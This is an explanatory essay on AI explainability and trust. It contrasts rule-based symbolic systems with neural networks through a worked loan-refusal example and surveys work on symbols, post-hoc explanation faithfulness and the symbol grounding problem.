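# Explainability, trust and the choice between symbolic and sub-symbolic AI

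## The argument that symbols make AI decisions trustworthy

In artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system made a particular decision. It matters most for decisions that harm someone, as when a bank refuses a loan or a court keeps a defendant in jail. Researchers disagree about which kinds of system can provide it, and much of the disagreement follows an old division in the field between symbolic and sub-symbolic systems. Symbolic systems work with discrete tokens that stand for things, such as the terms in a rule or a logical formula. Sub-symbolic systems work with patterns of numbers, and a single number usually doesn't correspond to anything people have a name for.

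In the 1970s and 1980s, programs that gave expert advice were mostly collections of rules, and a user could ask which rules had led to a conclusion. Neural networks, the main sub-symbolic systems, later proved much better at learning from raw data such as images and text. But Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) write in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, that people struggle to understand how a large network reaches its output, and that this opacity undermines trust. Many researchers therefore hold that an AI system earns trust by making decisions with symbols that people understand, which a neural network cannot do by itself.

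### One applicant and two systems

Take an invented bank and an invented applicant with a yearly income of 28,000 and a debt ratio of 0.45, which means that 45 per cent of the income goes on repaying debts. The bank could decide by a single rule. A rule is an instruction that attaches an action or a conclusion to stated conditions, and this one reads:

*Refuse if income is below 30,000 and the debt ratio is above 0.4.*

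Both conditions hold, so the rule system refuses the loan.

The bank could instead use a neural network, a program that computes its output from layers of weighted sums. A training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs fit past data (here, the records of earlier borrowers). This toy network takes income in tens of thousands, x1 = 2.8, and the debt ratio in tenths, x2 = 4.5. Two units in its middle layer each compute a weighted sum and turn any negative result into zero:

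h1 = max(0, x2 − x1) = 1.7

h2 = max(0, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3) = 0.65

The values 1.7 and 0.65 are activations, the numbers that units produce for a given input. The network combines them into a score:

1.2·h1 − 0.8·h2 − 1 = 0.52

It refuses any applicant whose score is above zero, so this applicant fails here too.

Now the applicant asks the bank why it refused them. If the bank used the rule, a clerk can answer at once that the applicant's income was under 30,000 and debts took more than 40 per cent of it. The clerk can add that an income of 30,000, or debts at 40 per cent of income, would have been enough.

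If the bank used the network, the literal answer is that 0.52 is greater than zero. A clerk who goes one step further back finds 1.7 and 0.65. The unit h1 measures how far the debt figure exceeds the income figure, and could loosely be called "debt burden". Bankers have no word for h2, which rises with both income and debt. Because h2 counts in the applicant's favour, more debt makes a refusal less likely through this unit, although it makes a refusal more likely in the network as a whole.

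A patient clerk could still work out what would have changed the decision. For applicants close to this one, the three formulas reduce to 0.8·x2 − 1.6·x1 + 1.4, and setting this to zero shows that the network would have approved the loan at an income of 31,250, or at a debt ratio of 0.385. But this network has six weights, and real ones commonly have billions. A language model, for example, is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and constants that training sets) and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody can do the clerk's calculation by hand for a model that large.

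Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often call on symbolic tools such as combinatorial solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers.

### What counts as an explanation

Writers on this subject use several words loosely, and the loan case helps to define them. A system is *transparent* if people can inspect it, whether or not they understand what they see. The rule and the toy network are both transparent once the bank publishes them. Kimi K3 is also transparent in this limited sense, because its developer released the weights for anyone to download. A system is *interpretable* if a person can understand from the model itself how it reaches its decisions. People can do this easily with the rule and with effort with the toy network, but they can't do it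 with Kimi K3.

An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why a system made a decision. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) also uses a loan refusal to illustrate the different forms an explanation can take. A bank might report only that debt and income mattered most. It might give a chain of reasons, from the applicant's debt level and the bank's limit to the risk that follows from exceeding it. Or it might say what would have changed the outcome, as the clerk did with the figure of 30,000.

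Suppose next that the bank uses the network to decide but gives the applicant the rule as its reason. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, one produced after the decision by a method separate from the one that made it. The rule gives the same verdict as the network on this applicant, and the applicant understands it. So the applicant finds better-paid work and reapplies with an income of 30,500 and the same debt ratio, but the network refuses again because the score is still 0.12. The bank's letter was clear and persuasive but not *faithful*, because a faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the decision.

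Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the standard distinction between an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. They consider a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, uses the same distinction and treats testing faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models. The applicant is in a worse position than the researcher to assess faithfulness because, as Molina notes, a user can judge whether an explanation is easy to understand, but only someone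 who knows the system's internal processes can judge its fidelity.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate who will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using interpretable models from the start, because they supply their own explanations.

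"Must be wrong" seems too strong a claim about all post-hoc accounts. The clerk's calculation that an income of 31,250 would have secured the loan is exactly true of the network, though it leaves out nearly everything about how the network treats other applicants. Rudin's objection applies to explanations that substitute a second model for the first, but much less to partial accounts derived from the network itself.

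### The four premises

With these words in place, the case for symbols comes down to four premises:

1. Symbols stand for things that people already have names for.
2. A symbolic decision leaves a trace in those terms.
3. People can follow the trace and check it.
4. Being able to check makes trust warranted, which is to say that people trust the system because it really is trustworthy for the task.

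Few authors set the argument out in this form, but each step has defenders. Molina states the step about names most plainly, saying that users can directly understand the symbols in a symbolic model because they use the same symbols to describe the same things. Banks and applicants' households used the words "income" and "debt ratio" before anyone wrote a program.

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) make an early and influential case for the trace. They argue for neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbolic reasoning, and they think trustworthy AI needs both. In their view, a store of symbolic knowledge explains individual cases better than a network does because it offers "a trace (a proof history)", while a network can only show activation spreading from layer to layer. The rule system's trace has three lines: 28,000 is below 30,000; 0.45 is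 above 0.4; therefore refuse. A bank with ten thousand rules could still print those three lines for this applicant if no other rule had played a part.

The argument covers only individual cases. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb allow that a large knowledge base, taken as a whole, may be no more explainable than a large network. They mention random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a readable series of tests, but people still find the forest opaque. The argument therefore depends on the trace of each decision, and including symbols somewhere in a system adds little without one.

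A large advantage of this kind of trace over the bank's misleading letter is that the applicant reads the same steps that the program carried out, so the explanation is faithful without further work. The advantage shrinks when a network supplies the symbols. If a network reads a photographed payslip and passes "income: 28,000" to the rule, the trace begins with that figure and does not show how the network arrived at it. Marra and colleagues note that, in neuro-symbolic systems generally, such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not by themselves explain how the neural part produced its symbols.

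Whether people can follow a trace is an empirical question that logic can't settle. Stan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, warn that symbolic form alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result. Understanding depends largely on the number and length of the conditions and on how the designer groups and names them. They also found few studies with human participants in the literature they reviewed. Many papers apparently just assume that people can follow a trace.

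*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) makes the most explicit connection between checking an AI system's reasoning and trusting its decisions. It starts from the finding that people working with an AI system have on average done worse than the better of the two would have done alone, partly because people accept bad advice and reject good advice. The paper argues that symbols people understand would give person and machine a common language, and that users who could inspect the reasoning behind a recommendation could better decide whether to accept it. One example is a map of causal links between symptoms and diseases, which a doctor could compare with a patient's history.

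The loan shows why this is attractive. Suppose a programmer types 300,000 into the rule where the bank meant 30,000. The next trace contains the line "28,000 is below 300,000", and any clerk who reads it will see that something is wrong. If a weight in the network is ten times too large, the activations also change, but no clerk knows what to expect them to be. People have a fair chance of noticing mistakes in a symbolic system, so a bank that keeps looking and finds none has a real reason to be confident in it.

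Even so, this is probably the boldest of the four premises. The trace lets a clerk confirm that the refusal follows from the rule, but it would be just as clear if the rule were a bad one. To check whether people with incomes under 30,000 and debt ratios over 0.4 in fact fail to repay, the clerk would need repayment records, which the trace does not contain. Scaraggi and colleagues offer a conceptual framework, illustrated with semi-autonomous driving and security alerts, so their claim about better decisions is a prediction that still needs experimental support.

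### The contrast with neural networks

Defenders of symbols usually add that a purely sub-symbolic system fails the first premise and therefore all the others. They argue that its numbers do not match human names, so it leaves no trace in familiar terms that people could follow or check. Molina makes the comparison directly, observing that learned weights do not correspond to the symbols people use, so people cannot read meaning from the weights.

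AI that cannot explain its decisions can be hard to use in practice. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (2026) describes a project that responds to a complaint about most factory AI tools: they cannot explain their decisions, so plant engineers are slow to trust or act on them. The team is linking a network that spots flaws in welds to a graph of engineering facts, such as the fact that moving the electrode too fast can leave pores in the metal. The system could then name a likely cause and suggest a new setting for a welder to check. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI's opacity rules it out of some mortgage assessments because the law requires lenders to explain those decisions.

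Amodei responds to the same complaint by wanting better methods for looking inside networks instead, which exposes a gap in the contrast claim. If the four premises hold, symbols offer one route to warranted trust. The conclusion that neural networks cannot earn such trust also needs two disputable assumptions, namely that nobody can recover familiar concepts from a network's numbers and that checking the reasoning is the only good ground for trust.

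d'Avila Garcez and Lamb themselves now take a more graded view. With Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, they place representations on a spectrum that runs from the internal numbers of a network, through graphs and natural language, to formal logic. They also discuss AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, in which a neural network proposes steps and a program called Lean checks the proof. AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result on the way to the theorem. A mathematician can nonetheless rely on the finished proof, because Lean has verified every step of it.

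## What makes a representation symbolic or sub-symbolic

The best-known definition of "symbol" in AI doesn't mention human vocabulary, although the first premise, that symbols stand for things people already have names for, can be mistaken for a definition. Later writers who contrasted symbols with the contents of neural networks included human vocabulary in their accounts, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

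### Physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon's 1976 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains symbols, expressions and processes. Symbols are physical patterns, such as an arrangement of charges in a memory chip. Expressions are symbols arranged in some physical relation, such as side by side. Processes create, change, copy and destroy expressions. In the bank's program, "income" and "30,000" are symbols, "income below 30,000" is an expression, and the step that adds "refuse" to the applicant's file is a process.

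An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can "affect the object itself or behave in ways dependent on the object". The entry "28,000" designates the applicant's income because the program's next step depends on that income. A system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. The bank's computer interprets "refuse" when it runs the routine that prints the refusal letter.

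Newell and Simon write that designation came late to computing. Logicians had treated their subject as a game with meaningless tokens, and Alan Turing's theoretical machines of the 1930s read and wrote zeros and ones that stood for nothing in particular. Designation came in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique in which one list can contain the memory addresses of others. Colleagues kept asking which list held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating further symbol structures. The model case of designation was therefore a pointer from one part of a computer's memory to another, and nobody outside the machine needed a name for what it pointed to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad later raised the problem of how such tokens could be about incomes, or anything else in the world.

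Newell and Simon add several conditions, and the one about arbitrariness matters most here. A symbol may designate any expression, and nothing about the symbol itself determines which one. A programmer could make the token "income" point to a table of shoe sizes. The system must also have expressions for every process it can perform, and ways to create any expression and modify it in any way. Expressions must persist until something explicitly changes or deletes them, and the system must be able to hold a practically unlimited number of them.

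The *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show such intelligence. The hypothesis is an empirical claim and could be false. The strength of today's neural networks casts doubt on the "necessary" half, unless analysis shows that those networks are themselves symbol systems.

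Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is about intelligence, and a machine could meet all its conditions with expressions that no human could read. They do remark that programs are not black boxes, because people designed both the hardware and the software and can look inside them, but nobody designs the weights of a trained network in that sense.

The definition of designation is loose enough to include a thermostat. An old-fashioned one contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns the heating on. Given the position of the strip, the device affects the room's temperature and behaves in a way that depends on it, which seems to be all the definition requires. But the strip fails the other conditions, because its bend can't be reassigned to stand for something else, disappears when the room warms up, and can't be combined with other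 bends in a longer expression. A digital thermostat that stores "19.5" and compares it with "20" comes closer to meeting them, but is still far too limited to be a full symbol system.

Simon later took a broad view of what counts as a symbol. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, complain that Vera and Simon stretched the physical symbol system hypothesis too far by applying it to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. According to Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, if every signal is a symbol, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that a digital machine could be intelligent. The argument about trust would then weaken, because the activation 0.65 in the toy loan network would also be a symbol, and a preference for symbolic systems would no longer exclude anything.

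### Smolensky's subsymbols

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives a narrower notion of symbol and the classic account of what neural networks have instead. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. In the older tradition that Smolensky was arguing against, programs manipulate symbols that refer to things in the world and mean roughly what English words mean. He calls the activities of single units in a network *subsymbols*, and says that they differ from symbols in both meaning and operation.

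Symbols and subsymbols differ in how fine-grained their meanings are. A symbolic program uses one symbol where a network uses many subsymbols, each standing for a feature finer than the concepts people consciously apply to the task. Smolensky's example is a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tenses. People describing that task talk about "go" and "went". The network's units stood for features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and it represented "go" as a large pattern across those units.

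Unlike symbols, subsymbols take part in arithmetic. A symbolic program can fetch an item from memory in a single step, while a network may need a large number of small numerical operations to do the same.

Smolensky thinks these two differences go together. A symbolic program can use simple meanings because its operations can be as complicated as the programmer likes. A network's units do little more than add up their inputs and transform the sum, so the complexity has to be in what the units mean. This may be why bankers have no word for what unit h2 in the toy network represents. A quantity useful to such a simple unit may not be one that anybody has wanted to talk about.

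Whether a system is symbolic depends on the level of description. One objection is that the distinction is empty, since each kind of system can simulate the other. Nearly all neural networks run on digital computers, and the toy network is a short list of formulas. Smolensky replies that the symbols in such a program stand for activations and connection strengths. In the bank's code, for example, "h2" stands for a number inside the network, not a lending concept. For the applicant, the relevant level is the one at which the system represents incomes and debts.

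Smolensky also concludes that, if networks work as he supposes, only a description in terms of units can be complete, formal and precise. This matters for explanation because any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. For example, the income of 31,250 that the clerk worked out for the toy network is exact but incomplete. Smolensky presents this idea as a hypothesis, and says he is formulating it, not arguing for its scientific merit.

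### Why knowledge in words is easy to check

Before introducing the sub-symbolic alternative, Smolensky explains the value of expressing knowledge as explicit statements, such as "energy is conserved", and using logic to draw conclusions from them. Many people can access knowledge in this form. It is also reliable, because different people, or the same person on different days, can check whether a conclusion follows. Novices can use it too, since drawing the inferences takes very little experience of the subject.

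Smolensky says these merits matter because science is a cultural activity. Knowledge that only one person has is of limited use to anyone else. If researchers draw different conclusions from the same theory, they can't agree on whether an experiment has refuted it. A beginner with a procedure to follow can start doing the task and gain experience that way. He observes that the laws of a nation and the rules of an organisation have similar requirements, because they too aim for a decision system that "resides outside any single person".

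In a disputed loan, for example, the applicant, the clerk, an auditor and possibly a judge all need to examine the same grounds and agree on whether those grounds lead to a refusal. Most of them have never assessed a loan. The bank's rule and the toy network's formulas are equally public and reliable, but a novice could use the rule and would struggle with the formulas.

Human experts often can't explain their decisions any better than a neural network can. Smolensky notes that an expert's knowledge is neither publicly accessible nor completely reliable, and that it depends entirely on long experience. A loan officer with thirty years' experience who rejects an application because something about it feels wrong can't give others a rule to check. Many researchers had assumed that such experts follow rules unconsciously. Smolensky reports that connectionists had come to doubt this, partly because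 programs built on that assumption were brittle and partly because writing down common sense as rules seemed impractical. If the doubts are justified, requiring decisions to be made in explicit symbols would rule out much skilled human judgement as well as neural networks.

### Parts that keep their meaning

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on connectionism from the same year, instead consider it essential to a symbolic system that a complex representation contains simpler ones as parts, that its meaning follows from those parts and their arrangement, and that the machine's processes respond to the arrangement. They deny that fine-grained features are peculiar to networks, since researchers in the symbolic tradition, which they call "Classical", had long analysed speech sounds, visual scenes and word meanings into features.

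They illustrate this with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever a string of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. Given "A&B", it writes "A", which is literally a piece of the "A&B". The same rule works for much longer expressions, where the machine writes everything on the left-hand side. The network has a node labelled "A&B", a node labelled "A", and a connection that passes activity from the first to the second. Although the label "A&B" contains an "A", the node it labels has no such part.

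Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument that mental representations have parts is about human thought. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might lack it, because any page can be learned without the others. Systematicity makes sense if both sentences consist of the same words, each contributing roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs (*compositionality*). Thought seems to be systematic in the same way, so they infer that mental representations also have reusable parts. A connectionist network gives no reason to expect systematicity, because a designer could include a node for John's loving the girl and leave out the reverse. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents things, although a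 network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

Connectionists replied that parts don't keep a fixed meaning. Smolensky argues that a network would form one representation of "coffee" from cans with and without coffee and quite another from trees with and without it, with only a family resemblance between the two. *The Hearts of Symbols* (Touretzky, 1993) describes work by Elman in which a network represents the same symbol differently in different contexts. Such a symbol is a cluster of points in a continuous space, which training produces without anyone specifying it. Symbols could then emerge from the numbers, and the network would approximately follow rules that it doesn't contain.

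Fodor and Pylyshyn think that a family resemblance between a word's meanings in different contexts is too weak to support reasoning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. *Systematicity redux* presents a dilemma for connectionism, which is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, but is no alternative to the symbolic theory if it does so by building a symbol system out of network parts.

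The dilemma probably matters more to psychologists than to engineers, because today's language models handle both sentences about John and the girl and are equally useful however they do it. But the inner workings matter for explanation, and here Fodor and Pylyshyn offer a useful condition, that the structure of the symbols must *cause* the system's behaviour. A machine that contains symbolic expressions but does not depend on their structure fails this test. The bank's network would fail even if the rule were printed beside every refusal, because the rule's structure would not cause the refusals.

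Compositionality also helps people read explanations. A clerk who has learned what "income" means in one rule can understand it in the others. If its meaning changed from rule to rule, as that of Smolensky's "coffee" does with context, the clerk would have to relearn it each time.

### Discrete form and shared meaning

These accounts involve two easily confused properties, discrete form and shared meaning, and the bank's rule has both. A representation has discrete form if it consists of separate tokens that rules can combine. It has shared meaning if its parts stand for things the people concerned already have names for.

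By Smolensky's criteria, a decision tree can be symbolic in operation but sub-symbolic in meaning. A car might detect pedestrians with a tree of tests on the raw pixels of a camera image. The tree first checks whether the brightness of pixel 4,117 is above 131 and, if it is, whether that of pixel 9,850 is below 60. After twenty such tests, it reports "pedestrian" and the car brakes. The tree can print a perfectly faithful trace, and anyone can check each comparison. But nobody recognises pedestrians by the brightness of pixel 4,117, so a passenger who reads all twenty lines still won't know what the car responded to.

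Changing the names is another way to separate the two properties. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized habits in AI research, including one he called "wishful mnemonics", according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. *Truly Part of You* describes one of his targets, programs that represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a token HAPPINESS to a token STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advised programmers to replace such names with machine-generated labels and see whether they still admired the system. He wrote that the statement "looks much more dubious" with G1073 in place of STATE-OF-MIND.

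McDermott wanted to stop programmers from fooling themselves about what their programs understood, but the test is just as instructive on the loan rule:

*If G0018 is below 30,000 and G0019 is above 0.4, conclude G0020.*

As long as the programmer replaces each name everywhere it occurs, the computer will refuse exactly the same people, because it responds only to which tokens match. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the labels on a network's nodes "play no role at all" in its operation, whereas changing the symbols of a Classical machine changes what it does. That contrast holds for changes that disturb the structure. Consistent renaming preserves the structure, so the choice of English names affects a rule system's operation no more than a network's.

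The renaming also shows that the merits Smolensky identified have different sources. Reliability and ease of use came largely from the rule's discrete form. Two clerks who have the applicant's values for G0018 and G0019 will still agree that G0020 follows, and a clerk on the first day in the job could work it out. Public access depended on the English words, and no useful access remains without them, since the applicant can't even tell that the rule concerns money.

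People can also wrongly assume that a familiar name means the same thing to everyone. If the field "income" holds income before tax and the applicant takes it to mean take-home pay, the applicant will misunderstand the trace even though it reads smoothly. The only remedy is to compare the name with what goes into the field.

A representation can also have a meaning that people share and still not be a symbol. Touretzky discusses a network by Regier that learned spatial words from cartoon images and could output a 1 when one object was above another. Although this output is discrete and stands for a familiar word, Touretzky holds that the model contains no symbols, because symbols combine with one another to make larger representations and nothing in the model combines its outputs. If a programmer added a rule that used "above" as one of its conditions, the output would work as a symbol.

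Word vectors are even less discrete. A *word vector* is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a network learns for a word from the contexts in which the word appears. In an invented example with only two numbers, "income" might be (0.8, 0.1), "salary" (0.7, 0.2) and "pedestrian" (−0.5, 0.9). The distance between "income" and "salary" is about 0.14, and between "income" and "pedestrian" about 1.53. Because "income" and "salary" are close, a network can apply what it has learned about incomes to salaries. Smolensky points out that tokens have no such distances. A rule system treats "income" and "salary" as different, and a rule about one does not apply to the other until someone adds a rule to connect them.

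The whole vector corresponds to a familiar word, but the 0.8 by itself usually corresponds to nothing. A clerk who knows that a vector stands for "income" still can't follow what happens when the network multiplies it by thousands of weights and adds the results to other vectors. The first premise therefore needs both shared meaning and discrete form to support the rest of the argument. Discrete form divides a trace into separate lines, and shared meaning ensures that each line is about something the reader recognises. Using symbols guarantees only discrete form, so the designers have to supply the shared meaning by choosing tokens that match people's concepts and making sure that they continue to match.

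A language model's input and output have both properties. The model divides text into *tokens*, which are mostly words or pieces of words, and gives each an identifying number that is arbitrary in Newell and Simon's sense. Its output consists of the same tokens. In between, it converts them into vectors and computes with weighted sums until it has a probability for every token that might come next. Researchers have found mechanisms inside some models that resemble symbol manipulation, but the basic operations are numerical throughout. When a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back, the words influence what follows, much as an expression influences a symbolic program, but numerical computation still produces each new word. A bank could therefore receive a clear, orderly loan assessment in English and be unable to tell from the text alone whether the steps it describes had produced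 the decision.

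## How symbols come to refer to things in the world

People who agree on what the word "income" means can still be wrong about how the token "income" in a program relates to anyone's earnings. *Grounding* is the link that makes a symbol, or a state inside a machine, refer to something in the world. Designation in Newell and Simon's sense does not guarantee grounding, because one token can designate another in the same computer. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's tokens could have a meaning of their own when the machine handles them only by their shape and their meanings seem to be in the heads of the people who read them.

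### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Harnad starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing by hand everything that a Chinese-speaking computer program does. He receives strings of Chinese characters, follows rules about their shapes, and sends back strings that a native speaker could have written. He would understand none of it, and he concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

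Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more characters to look up. For someone who already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible. Codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient languages, because they could draw on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could never do it. He adds in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary.

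One reply, which Harnad attributes to Jerry Fodor among others, is that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. A camera, for example, supplies patterns of light, but the system still needs a way to recognize horses in them.

Harnad saw a practical symptom of this problem in the programs of the time. A program might describe a scene and answer questions about it sensibly for a while, then turn out not to have the information that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad thought the programmers had been reading their own knowledge into the symbols, and that adding more symbols would only define symbols in terms of other symbols, as a dictionary defines words using other words.

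### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's remedy builds symbols from the senses upwards, in three layers.

The lowest layer consists of *iconic representations*, internal copies that preserve the shape an object, such as a horse, casts on the retina. A person or machine can judge how alike two things look by laying one copy over another. This is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to recognise either as a horse.

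Recognition needs *categorical representations*. The shapes of horses blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys, so copies of those shapes aren't enough to tell the animals apart. A detector has to reduce each copy to the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things people might confuse with them. Harnad thinks people learn most of these detectors from experience, and proposes neural networks as a natural mechanism. A network would receive the copies with feedback about their names, and adjust its weights until it named them correctly.

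At this stage "horse" is still only a response that the system makes when a horse is present. It becomes a symbol when it can combine with other names into statements about what belongs to which category. Suppose that the system has grounded "horse" in this way, and "stripes" too. It can then acquire a further symbol by description alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra, but had learned to identify horses and stripes, could in principle recognise one at first sight. The symbol "zebra" gets its grounding from the symbols "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad expects that the rest of a language could be built from a grounded basic vocabulary in the same way.

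Harnad proposes testing whether the resulting system meets the formal criteria for a symbol system and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both tests, its symbols no longer have only the meanings an interpreter gives them. Harnad grants that this would still not guarantee subjective meaning, the kind a person experiences.

### What a readable trace leaves open

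Suppose a wildlife camera works on Harnad's plan and prints its reasoning: "horse: yes; stripes: yes; therefore zebra". If every horse in its training photographs was standing in a meadow and the other animals were indoors, its horse detector may have learned to respond to grass. If it has, a striped deckchair on a lawn will produce the same output as a zebra. The printed reasoning is easy to understand, its conclusion follows from the two findings, and it reports the symbolic steps faithfully. But the reader takes "horse" to mean a horse, while the camera uses the token for grass.

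This is a serious problem for the first premise of the argument for symbols, that symbols stand for things people already have names for. A familiar name shows only what the designer intended the token to stand for. To find out what the token responds to, someone has to show the camera horses without grass and grass without horses. Such tests resemble Harnad's behavioural test, and people can run them without reading the detector's weights.

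Harnad's remedy also makes symbols rely on the kind of system that people who argue for symbols distrust. Each basic symbol depends on a detector, probably a neural network, so a machine that finds horses on its own must include some computation that people can't read. If designers keep everything in readable symbols, a person has to look at the photographs and type in "horse".

The bank from the earlier example takes this last course. An employer issues a payslip, the applicant hands it in and a clerk types 28,000. People maintain the link between the token and the money, and an auditor can trace it step by step. Harnad accepts such systems in another footnote, where he writes that grounding is strictly a problem for those who want to model the mind, and that a symbol system which does its job doesn't need intrinsic meaning. It matters much more to the bank's customers that the "income"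 field reliably tracks people's incomes than that the program means anything by it. The same is true for passengers in a car that brakes for pedestrians, although no clerk links the car's tokens to the road.

### Has anyone solved the problem?

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), a review of fifteen years of attempts, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi required that a solution not presuppose the meanings it is supposed to explain. Designers may give a system sensors and the ability to compute, but they may not install meanings in advance or supply them later from outside. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that no proposal had met this condition. Harnad's own scheme has trouble with it because the network learns from feedback about names, and somebody who can already recognise horses has to provide that feedback.

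Three years later the AI researcher Luc Steels published the paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?* He bases his case largely on experiments in which artificial agents play naming games, for example about coloured samples. One agent picks a sample and produces a word for it, and another guesses which sample the word refers to. Both then adjust their words and categories according to whether the guess was right. The agents develop a shared vocabulary, along with the colour categories behind it, without a programmer telling them what any word means.

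A strict critic could reply that the designers still chose the game and decided what counts as success. They built meaning into the system by doing so only if a goal is already a kind of meaning, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle that.

But the ban on outside help may be a poor guide when the goal is explanation. Agents that invent their own colour terms might divide colours where no human language does, and their words would then mislead human readers despite being properly grounded. A person who relies on a trace wants "horse" to mean what people mean by it, and the obvious way to achieve this is to teach the system human categories. This help from a designer makes a readable system more useful, even though it would undermine a demonstration that meaning can arise from nothing.

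### The same question for vectors

A language model trained only on text seems to be in the position that Harnad thought hopeless, with a vast amount of text and no other contact with the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually answers in place of one of the speakers. It has never come across the coconuts the speakers write about, so its replies seem to mean something only to the person who reads them.

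In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend Harnad's question to neural networks, asking how vectors that a network manipulates purely by their numerical values could refer to things in the world without depending on a human interpreter. They set aside the question of whether language models understand anything, on which the field "remains deeply divided" (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

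Much of the confusion, they think, comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for five different links.

| Kind of grounding | What it links | Example for "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | the word and actual horses |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | the word and a stored image of a horse |
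| Relational | a word and other words | "horse" with "mare" and "animal" |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of a word | settling that "the horse" is the grey one by the gate |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of information | the word and a database entry on horses |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another but don't explain how the second gets its meaning. A stored image of a horse or a database entry for "horse" needs something to make it about horses, just as the word does. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

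Coelho Mollo and Millière count Harnad's remedy as sensorimotor grounding and reject it for this reason. That seems a little unfair, because Harnad never claimed that the copies mean anything by themselves. He described the link between horses and detectors as causal, formed through a history of dealing with horses. Their own account also relies on causes and history, though they explain in much more detail what each contributes.

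### How a language model might refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their theory on existing theories of how brain states represent things. On their account, a state inside a system must first carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The system must also use the state because of that information. But information alone doesn't explain how a state can be wrong. If a horse detector also fires at cows in the dark, something has to make this an error, since otherwise it would be a detector of horses and cows in the dark.

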